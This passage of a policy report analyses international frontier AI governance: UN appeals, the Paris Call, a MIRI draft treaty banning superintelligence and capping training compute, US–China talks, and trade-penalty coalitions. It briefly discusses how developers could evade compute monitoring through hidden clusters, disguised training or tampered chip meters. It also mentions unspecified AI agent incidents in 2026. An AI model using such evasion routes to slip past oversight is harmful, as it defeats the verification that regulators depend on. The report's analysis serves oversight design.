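The Call had 22 initial supporters from 20 countries and the European Commission; Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The next day, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries, perhaps because Finland has two names on the list. The supporters included the leaders of Germany, Canada and Australia, as well as those of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan has joined both the American and the Chinese groupings.

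The United States, China, Britain, France, India and Japan were missing, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Their absence weakens the first demand most, because the signatories can require tests for models sold in their own markets, but the US government has the most direct authority over the developers whose agents caused the incidents of 2026. Two days before the launch, President Donald Trump had vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry.

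Other absentees did not oppose international rules. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said in the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency, as Stanciuc reported. France gathered signatures for its own Paris declaration in November.

Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, told the General Assembly on 22 September that a common legal framework for AI was long overdue and urged states to move faster towards a UN convention, according to Jahangir and Hendrix. His foreign minister had signed the Call, which cannot impose legal duties. A convention could, but the lax states that worry supporters of universal coverage would be free to stay out. Argentina might be one of them, since Milei spoke against pre-emptive regulation on 23 September.

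Guterres asked member states at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November to develop within a year a "globally inclusive" framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported that when the summit closed, he described its joint appeal more cautiously, as a call for states to begin discussions. He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to hold governments to the deadline.

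### Breadth against strictness

Critics of universal agreements object that wide membership tends to weaken obligations and slow negotiation. When negotiators seek consensus, a government that dislikes an obligation can hold out until the others soften it, and each added government makes a holdout more likely. *With China and the US locked in an AI race*, an opinion article in Mint, dismissed the declaration from the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi as language that dozens of countries could sign "without changing a thing".

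Negotiations are also slow. In September 2025 the campaign Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. Fourteen months later Guterres was still asking them to start discussing a framework.

Smaller groups do not always do better. The military principles from A Coruña are not binding, and the Council of Europe's convention is not yet in force. Governments' reluctance may matter more than their number. But where negotiators must choose between breadth and strictness, the earlier example gives a rough idea of the stakes. Suppose again that 50 developers each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a weak rule halves a developer's risk while a strict rule removes it.

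| Measures in force | Yearly chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5% |
| Weak rule for all 50 | 22.2% |
| Strict rule for 45, nothing for the other five | 4.9% |
| Strict rule for 45, but five of them move to uncovered states | 9.6% |
| Strict rule for 45, weak rule for the other five | 2.5% |

On these invented figures, a strict rule that leaves out some states is much safer than a weak rule that covers them all, even if some developers move. Applying the weak rule to the other five states then halves the remaining risk.

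Supporters of universal coverage can answer the objection in the same way, with a light duty for every state and stricter duties for the few that host frontier developers or very large data centres. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* says that coordination does not require identical regulation everywhere, but must deal with the gaps that cross-border development and use create. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported that Guterres, in Bridgetown, also avoided a one-size-fits-all model and asked for common terms and comparable assessments.

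Incident reporting would make a good light duty. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* suggests a standard definition of a critical incident and a deadline of about 72 hours for companies to report one. OpenAI took far longer than that in the Medicare case. A state with no AI industry could do its part with a contact point and a few trained people.

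A framework convention would suit this arrangement. Its parties first agree on general aims and institutions, then negotiate stricter protocols that each state can join or decline. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, proposes such a treaty for AI. A single treaty can also set different duties for different groups of states, as the Montreal Protocol did by giving developing countries more time to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

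But reporting alone would not solve the weakest-link problem. A developer in a state with only the reporting duty could report every incident on time and go on training a dangerous model. Every state would also have to commit to applying the strict rules as soon as anyone on its territory trained a model above an agreed threshold. This would require little of most states today. But a government that hopes to attract AI companies with lax rules, as Argentina's does, would have to give up that plan before any of them arrived.

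## The case that the United States and China must agree first

Most governments in worldwide talks would have no frontier AI developer to restrain. Some researchers would therefore start with the United States and China, home to most of these developers, and bring in other states once the two had agreed on terms. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a detailed treaty of this kind for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want the treaty to eventually cover every country because they believe a superintelligence, an AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction no matter who built it.

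### Why start with two states

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A deal between the two would therefore give them roughly four times as long as an American pause, and they could use that time to bring other countries into the agreement.

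Two governments also have fewer positions to reconcile than 193. In *Part III* of a series on chips that could enforce AI rules, Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out that if every member must approve a new rule, each extra member slows the decision, and the member most willing to take risks decides how strict the rule can be. But talks between two rivals can also be slow. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing START I, which cut their nuclear arsenals.

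The plan also assumes that other states will either follow or lack the means to build advanced AI. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all of them to join, some reluctantly, either to gain security and access to AI infrastructure or to avoid sanctions. A state that refused would struggle to make its own AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML builds the lithography machines needed to produce them.

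However, TSMC is in Taiwan and ASML is in the Netherlands, so the United States and China could not close these chokepoints without help. Taiwan's status makes it hard for China to accept Taiwan as a party, so the draft suggests that Taiwan could declare itself bound without being one, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China's own chip industry is growing, which is another reason to include China in the agreement.

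### The MIRI draft, article by article

Articles I and II contain the definitions and the central promise, which is that no party may develop or deploy superintelligence. Because nobody knows at what point further progress would produce it, parties also may not permit work that materially advances towards it.

Article III creates an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. The Council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which runs the agreement from day to day. The technical body's director-general can change a training threshold at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

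Article IV limits training by the number of operations it takes:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written consent from both US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

The technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars. The ban on further training exists because governments cannot recall the powerful open-weight models already in circulation, but can forbid large changes to them.

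These limits are strict. The draft bans models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models were already above that limit. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can predict which scale of training is dangerous, and because developers need less computation each year to reach a given capability.

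Article V would give each party 120 days to bring every existing cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities. Each party would update its register of these clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. At that speed, they would reach 10²³, the limit on further training, in about 73 days, so an owner could exceed that limit using chips that nobody monitors.

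Article VI extends the tracking to new chips, from the factory to a declared facility. The technical body would normally approve sales of AI chips between parties, but any sale of the equipment that makes them would need the Council's consensus. Otherwise a state could join, build a chip industry and then leave. Article VII requires continuous monitoring of how the chips are used, through inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. If the technical body could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

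Articles VIII and IX, probably the most controversial part of the draft, restrict research. A limit on computation would achieve little if researchers kept finding ways to train better models with less of it. The draft therefore restricts work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, as well as the design of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in other countries and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

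Article X covers intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections of suspected sites. The parties would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum. A state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's request, at most 20 times a year. But the Council decides by consensus, and nothing in the article excludes the suspected state from the decision. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own data centre. The draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's council vote against it, and the state facing inspection has no vote.

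Article XI gives a state five days to answer another party's concern about its compliance. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. Here too, either member could block a finding against itself. Article XIII allows the technical body to test new models and use the results when reviewing the thresholds. Article XIV lets the Council's members amend the entire agreement by consensus. Other parties can suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years.

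Only parties could own AI chips in dangerous numbers, and the technical body would normally refuse to let anyone sell AI chips to states that had not joined. Sales to those states of any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, including phone processors, would also need its authorisation. Under Article XII, any party with credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware as a last resort, whether or not that state had joined. The other parties would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

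A party could not escape this by withdrawing. Article XV requires 12 months' notice, during which the state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked after it left.

### Would the leading state join?

A state that is winning a race has less reason to stop than one that is losing. Aarne and Petrie examine this with a game between two powers, designed to show when each would keep to an AI agreement and also applied to the decision to join. It has four variables:

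- U(C) is the value to a state of an agreement that both keep, set at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning an AI race without a catastrophe.
- P(doom) is the probability that a race ends in a catastrophe for both, which is worth 0.
- P(W|D) is the probability that a state wins the race if it defects, which for a state deciding whether to join means staying out.

Losing the race is also worth 0. Joining is therefore the better choice when:

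U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

For example, Aarne and Petrie suppose that the agreement is worth 1 to a state, that winning a race is worth 1.5, and that a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. The state should then join the agreement if its chance of winning is below about 74%. A leader with an 80% chance should stay out, because racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than the agreement.

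But small changes would reverse that decision. The leader should join if it puts the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, or if it values winning at less than about 1.39. The other state could also offer concessions that raise the value of the agreement to the leader above 1.08. It could afford to, since racing with a 20% chance of winning is worth only 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 to it. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe exceeds one third, even a state certain to win should join. (The general threshold is 1 − 1/U(W), not 1/U(W) as the report has it.)

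On this model, President Trump seems likely to stay out. In September 2026 he put the American lead over China at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November he called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A president who believes both would put P(W|D) high and P(doom) low. Scher and colleagues estimate the lead at six months, which would make it less secure, so the two governments' beliefs about the size of the gap matter as much as its actual size.

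The model probably makes joining look too attractive. It treats losing to a rival as no better than extinction, though most governments would surely prefer defeat. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, racing would be worth about 1.13 to the leader instead of 1.08. The model also leaves out third countries. An agreement between two powers is worth less to both if another country can win the race while they wait.

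Good monitoring would help keep both states in the agreement once they had joined. If each can quickly detect the other's cheating, the first to cheat gains only a small head start, and its chance of winning stays near 50%. With the example values, cheating is then worth 0.675, well below 1.

### Whether rivals can check each other

Critics of a US–China deal object that neither side could tell whether the other was cheating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 hardware-based methods of monitoring, verifying and enforcing AI rules, and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. The readiness ratings below are Ansari's, except the one for on-site inspection.

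| Method | What it could detect | Readiness | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing and usage records | Who rented which chips, and for how long | Usable now | Chips that developers own themselves; work split among providers |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a job looks like AI training | Usable now if the provider cooperates | Possibly, training disguised as other work |
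| Power and heat monitoring | Large data centres, including undeclared ones | Usable now for rough detection | Whether the centre is training AI or modelling the climate |
| On-site inspection | Number of chips, their connections and the declared work | Routine at nuclear sites, at an early stage for AI | Sites that nobody has found |
| Meters on the chips | How many operations each chip performs | Needs research; no working prototype | Chips without a meter, or with one that somebody has tampered with |

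The methods that work now were mostly built for cooperative users. Classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has tested them systematically against a developer trying to evade detection. False alarms would be a problem even among honest users. If one job in 100 were AI training and a classifier were 95% accurate on every kind of job, about 84% of its alerts would be false. Inspectors would need other evidence before accusing anyone.

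Finding secret sites is harder than watching known ones. According to Scher and colleagues, a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters below 100 may be very difficult to find. At the speed they assume, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would exceed the 10²⁴ limit in about 12 days, and one of 100 chips in about four months. Power use might not reveal such a cluster. Ansari notes that BLOOM, an open-weight model from 2022 that took roughly 4 × 10²³ operations to train, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, which is small compared with the load of a large data centre.

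A higher limit would be easier to verify. The same 1,000 chips would need about 14 months to train a model with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, like the one in this report's first example. That would give a whistleblower more time to come forward or an intelligence agency more time to trace the chips. With current methods, the two countries could probably catch a large secret project, but they could not be confident of catching every violation of the draft's limit.

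Inspectors at a declared site would have an easier task. At least with the methods of 2025, training a model takes far more communication between chips than running a finished one, so slow network cables would let the site run models but not train them. Inspectors could also repeat some of the declared work to check that the records were accurate. It would be much harder to tell whether an existing model was being used for forbidden work, such as research on its successor. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much, but they warned that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, as models improved.

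Meters on the chips could reduce the need for inspectors. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but the company designed them for debugging, and someone with access to the chip's firmware could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had it. Scher and colleagues think adding meters to existing chips could be faster, taking one to two years once somebody had developed the technology and located the chips.

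The two countries would also have to trust the device that meters the use of AI chips. Aarne and Petrie propose a separate security processor next to each chip, in a tamper-proof enclosure. If neither country trusted the other's design, each could supply a processor, and the chip would lock whenever the two processors gave different results. The countries would then have to trust only the enclosure and the part that compares the results.

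Random testing could catch tampering at the factory. If testers examined one device in 1,000 and always recognised a compromised one, they would have a 63% chance of detecting tampering that affected 1,000 devices, but only about a 10% chance if it affected 100. A spy who wanted to steal a powerful model might need to compromise only one device.

Research is even harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to follow many of their careers. But a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on a new method unnoticed.

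### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside trade in September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, called the exchanges candid and constructive. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described them as the two countries' first AI dialogue, though their officials had already met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024.

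At their White House summit, Xi urged AI safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence", and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The dialogue's next meeting is due by November.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was not clear which incidents would call for a message or what each side would have to tell the other. Trump said the same weekend that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Two days later, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

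US treasury secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail in a speech before the presidents met again. He said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and were still setting up the incident channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that he planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen and warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

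Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it was good to have guardrails, at least on a "minimal basis". Asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions (HuffPost Greece, *Τραμπ: Μιλήσαμε με τον Σι για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, 2026). According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

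The next day Bessent announced a more specific result. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quoted him describing it in two ways. He first said people should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes, then that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved. The second, narrower wording would not rule out AI choosing targets on its own in a smaller operation.

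VOA reported on 24 November that no written statement from the talks included the military understanding. The White House did put in writing a narrower understanding that Xi reached with Joe Biden in November 2024, which concerned only human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Still, both governments had declined to endorse the A Coruña principles on military AI. If Bessent's account is right, they have since accepted in private a version of something they turned down in a large meeting, which modestly supports starting with an agreement between them.

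These talks touch on two of the measures this report follows, incident reporting and testing before release, but not on a training limit. Scher and colleagues also recommend an incident hotline as one of the steps to take before an agreement. Competition over chips has continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. The MIRI draft would not require the United States to sell such chips to China. But it would forbid American developers to use their own chips for training above the limit, and Trump rejects global regulation of AI.

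### States without a vote

Third countries can object that a deal between two powers would bind people who had no say in it. This objection applies to the MIRI draft even for states that join. If Brazil joined, for example, a Brazilian university would need written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector to train a medium-sized model. Brazil's government could not vote on the thresholds, and the Council could change the terms after Brazil had joined. If Brazil stayed out, it would lose access to AI chips.

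Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The United States and China could lawfully refuse to sell chips in many circumstances, but an agreement between them could not give them the right to bomb a data centre in a third country. The draft appeals instead to the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not obviously one. The Council would review each strike afterwards, but the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

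Scher and colleagues would answer that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, including states that had no vote on the agreement. If they are right about the danger, a state could be better off under an unfair agreement than under none. But a government that doubts the danger would see the United States and China freezing everyone else's progress while keeping the models they already had. Some developing countries raised a similar suspicion during the talks on the Global Digital Compact.

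The draft allows the Council to admit more members and predicts that states with leverage over AI development will bargain for seats. The Netherlands has such leverage because of ASML, but a country that only uses AI has little to bargain with. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that smaller states may be hard to recruit if only major powers approve the rules, and suggest giving the smaller states a collective vote equal to a major power's. Under a unanimity rule, that vote would be a third veto. Smaller states would have more reason to join, but they could block a limit that Washington and Beijing both wanted.

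## The case for a coalition that restricts trade with non-members

A group of states could also adopt AI safety measures without waiting for the United States and China, and restrict trade with any state that did not join. The idea comes from environmental economics, where researchers have long studied why states free ride.

### Why few states join without a penalty

Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) models identical states that share a pollution problem. Nobody can force a state to act, so an agreement lasts only if each member does at least as well by staying as by leaving. Members choose the pollution cuts that are best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself.

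In a simple version with ten states, each state gains 1 from every unit of pollution that anyone cuts, and cutting q units costs a state q²/2. A state acting alone cuts one unit. In a coalition of k states, each member cuts k units, because every unit benefits all k members. With no agreement, each state has a net gain of 9.5.

| Members | Net gain to each member | Net gain to a member that leaves |
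|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

All ten states would be far better off if everyone joined, but each would do even better by leaving while the others stayed. A member of a coalition of k states, where k is at least two, is willing to stay only if (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0, so the largest stable coalition has three members, however many states there are. Barrett found larger stable coalitions under other assumptions about costs and benefits, but mainly where cooperation achieved little more than states would have achieved without it.

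A minimum participation clause on its own may not help much. If the agreement lapsed unless all ten states took part, a state that left would get 9.5 instead of 50, so it would presumably stay. But the other nine would get 41.5 each by carrying on without it, so they would be tempted to drop the clause, and a state thinking of leaving would know that.

In Barrett's model, each state's effort adds to a shared total, as it would if states reported AI incidents. A limit on AI training gives outsiders a stronger reason to stay out, because they would benefit from everyone else's restraint and could also take the lead in AI.

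### What a trade penalty changes

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) models a coalition that penalises countries for staying out. It divides the world into 15 regions with different economies and different losses from climate change. Members commit to a minimum domestic carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Without the tariff, the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little. With a target price of $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in nearly every region. At $100 per tonne, many regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff, the highest Nordhaus tried.

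Two of Nordhaus's assumptions matter for AI. The first is that tariffs this small slightly benefit the club's members, which makes their threat to impose them credible. The second is that outsiders do not retaliate, because governments would first have changed international trade law to forbid retaliation.

In a later paper, *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements* (1997), Barrett studied a ban on trade between members and non-members. He found that the threat of a ban could sustain full participation, in which case nobody would have to carry it out. But very low participation could also be stable, so the agreement needs a minimum participation clause to move states to full participation. The Montreal Protocol combined trade measures with such a clause.

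Suppose a state would lose 3 by joining an AI agreement, and gains 5 from the kind of trade a coalition could cut off. A coalition that accounts for 40% of this trade can impose a loss of 2, so the state stays out. At 70% the loss is 3.5, so the state joins. The tipping point is 60%, where the state loses 3 either way.

Below the tipping point, members bear the cost of the agreement and penalise outsiders without getting any of them to join. A clause that delays all obligations until the coalition covers slightly more than 60% of the trade would prevent this, so states could sign early at little risk.

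Real states face different costs of joining, so a small coalition can sometimes grow step by step. Suppose that a founder accounts for 20% of trade and that four other states, each with another 20%, have joining costs of 0.8, 1.8, 2.8 and 3.8. The founder can impose a loss of 1 on a non-member, which brings in the first state. The two together can impose a loss of 2, which brings in the second, and so on until all four have joined. But if the second state's cost were 2.2, the coalition would stop at 40% of trade, so a single state's cost can determine whether a coalition keeps growing.

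The cost of joining also depends on the AI safety measure. Suppose a state's trade is worth 5 in total. If incident reporting cost the state 0.5, it would join once the coalition covered more than 10% of that trade. If a training limit cost it 6, even the threat of losing all its trade would not bring it in. A trade penalty is probably best suited to measures that cost less, and to states that have no frontier developer to give up.

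### Three designs for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI: A Jurisdictional Certification Approach* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of companies or models. The organization would check whether each state's rules and enforcement met international standards. Certified states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states specialised chips. The design borrows from bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and finance.

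*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares this plan with others. Under the plan, a company would need a licence to train a model with more than a set number of operations. Trager and colleagues suggest 10²⁴, the level at which the MIRI draft bans training altogether. Providers of computing power could refuse to serve unlicensed companies.

To stay certified, a state would have to enforce the trade restrictions itself. Otherwise it could adopt the safety rules and still buy from states that ignored them, which would weaken the penalty for ignoring them. Scholefield and colleagues compare the approach to the EU's AI Act, which keeps non-compliant AI systems off the EU market. Both are forms of conditional market access, meaning that foreign products can be sold only if their maker or home state meets a set standard. But the EU checks the product,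 while certification would depend on the state, so a company with good safety practices would still lose its export markets if its home state were not certified. That would give the company a reason to press its government for better rules.

The ban on goods would be hard to apply. If the United States were uncertified, customs officers in Rotterdam would have to find out whether an American engineer had used an uncertified model to design a pump. If they assumed that every American company used one, the ban would cover most American exports, and few governments would carry out a threat that large. A threat to ban AI services and chips would be narrower but more credible.

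Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. AI safety institutes such as Britain's AISI would set a threshold for training computation. Public evaluators would examine any model above the threshold during its development, with access to its internal workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the parties would have to ensure that its development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it would not exempt an international research laboratory.

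This treaty's condition is a finding of risk, and its listed provisions include no penalty for staying out. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and benefit sharing the most promising incentives, but include neither in the treaty. They say the United States and China would have to join. These are the two hardest states to recruit, and the treaty offers them no specific reason to join other than the danger itself.

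The trigger is also uncertain. In 2024 AISI said evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues report a concern that the institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own countries. If so, an American institute would judge American models, and the other parties would have to accept its findings.

The third design, published in 2025, is an agreement among middle powers, states with some economic weight but no realistic chance of winning a race to superintelligence. Its drafters argue that no such state can stop the superpowers on its own. Without an agreement, each may have to ally with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty.

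The agreement would take effect once its signatories represented at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. They would also agree in advance on which kinds of AI research to treat as dangerous. If anyone conducted such research outside an accepted verification system, all members would impose penalties together, starting with tighter export controls and rising to targeted sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence, which raises the same legal problem as the military strikes in the MIRI draft.

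| | Jurisdictional certification | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Middle-power agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | A state lacks certification | AI safety institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk | Non-membership; then each step towards dangerous AI outside a verification system |
| Action or penalty | Import bans, possibly export controls on chips | Parties pause the model's development; no trade penalty | Export and import restrictions, rising to complete isolation |
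| First members | No required founders; the incentive would be stronger with the United States and China | Must include the United States and China | Middle powers, without assuming either superpower |

### Which 20%?

The population requirement of the middle-power agreement is harder to meet than the economic one. The EU and Britain produce roughly a fifth of the world's output at market exchange rates. But even if Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia joined them, the group would have only about 9% of the world's people. To meet the population requirement, it would also need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. The agreement therefore could not take effect with only rich countries as members, and large developing states could bargain over its terms.

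Neither figure measures the coalition's share of the trade it threatened to cut off, which was what mattered in the tipping example. A coalition with 20 per cent of the world economy might have hardly any of the chip industry, or nearly all of its chokepoints. MIRI's governance team argues that an agreement to halt superintelligence can work without worldwide adoption if the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. A group that included Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would have much of the first two, but American companies dominate cloud computing.

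A better clause might therefore name the suppliers whose home states must join, or set a minimum share of advanced chip production. That would give the coalition leverage from its first day, but it would also give each of those few states something close to a veto over whether the agreement started.

### The Paris Call, a coalition without penalties

On 9 November 2026, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, most of them by video. The resulting declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), aims for a predictable regulatory framework, rigorous evaluation standards, and quick results on transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification.

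In the full text published by the Government of the Netherlands, the signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They agree to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Developers promise to disclose their models' known risks and to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Including these stages is relevant because the incidents of 2026 happened during testing and internal research. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

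Other promises are weaker. Developers promise to support independent evaluation only where appropriate and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could argue that it already does this.

It isn't clear how many states signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, lists six states (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia). Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), which relays a statement from the Canadian prime minister's office, gives the same lists. The Dutch government's page adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI, for a total of nine states and nine companies.

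The Dutch list may include governments that only attended. The British and Japanese prime ministers took part in the meeting, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). But Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also counts Japan among the first supporters. The declaration is open to new signatories, so the number may change.

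Bessent joined the discussion for the United States, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Three of the most important American AI companies have accepted commitments that their own government has not, which a treaty between states could not have achieved. Google and Meta can benefit from shared test results and warnings without promising anything in return.

Stanciuc notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group that helped organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, said the declaration lacks teeth. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Libnanews reported that the French presidency's communiqué specified no timetable or sanctions. BetaKit's *Government of Canada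 signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also questioned how effective the commitments could be without the United States and China.

Barrett's model suggests that an agreement without penalties, like the Paris Call, will either stay small or ask for little. The Call has few state members so far, and its company signatories could claim to do most of what it asks already. Still, a coalition would need common tests and agreed definitions of incidents before it could penalise anyone for ignoring them, and the signatories have promised to work on both. If they later wanted to add penalties, the Netherlands would give them a chokepoint, because it controls exports of ASML's chipmaking machines.

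### Punishing members one by one

A superpower can answer a trade penalty with one of its own, and it can single out individual members. On 27 June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. Lithuania's exports to China collapsed after Lithuania let Taiwan open a representative office in Vilnius in 2021. The draft US warning to states that join WAICO is a similar threat over AI.

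In the tipping example, suppose a superpower threatens to impose a loss of 2 on a state if it joins. Joining now costs 5, as much as all the affected trade is worth, so no coalition is large enough to bring the state in. If ten members promised to share that loss equally, each would bear 0.2, and the tipping point would be 64%. But sharing protects a state only if the superpower singles it out. If the superpower could punish all ten at once, each would again bear a loss of 2.

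Under the proposed middle-power agreement, members would impose every penalty together, at thresholds announced in advance, so that retaliation would fall on the whole coalition. The EU already has a tool of this kind, the Anti-Coercion Instrument. Since December 2023, it has allowed the bloc to respond when a foreign government puts economic pressure on one member state. But the EU has a common trade policy and institutions to run it, which a new coalition that included India, Nigeria and South Korea would lack.

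A critic argued online that the United States could pressure members individually until some left. One of the drafters agreed that this was a good point and said the first version of the proposal did not address it. He suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. Such penalties would make members less likely to give in, but would also make states more reluctant to join. He thought the coalition would hold only if its members' leaders were deeply convinced that superintelligence threatened their countries, because a superpower could easily overcome weaker motives.

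This makes the agreement much less of an economic solution than it first appears. The penalty is meant to get states to join even if they do not care enough about the danger, but the first members have to care enough to withstand a superpower. The drafters accept that even complete economic isolation may not stop a superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach. The same critic estimated that this point would come two to five years before superintelligence arrives. The drafters propose starting early, while diplomacy and modest trade measures might still be enough.

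### Members that depend on foreign AI

A trade restriction also hurts the states that impose it. The tipping example left this out by assuming that joining always costs 3. If members cannot trade with outsiders, a state that joins a coalition covering 60% of its affected trade loses the other 40%, worth 2, and pays 5 in total. Staying out costs it only 3. With s as the coalition's share of the trade, the state joins only if:

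5s > 3 + 5(1 − s)

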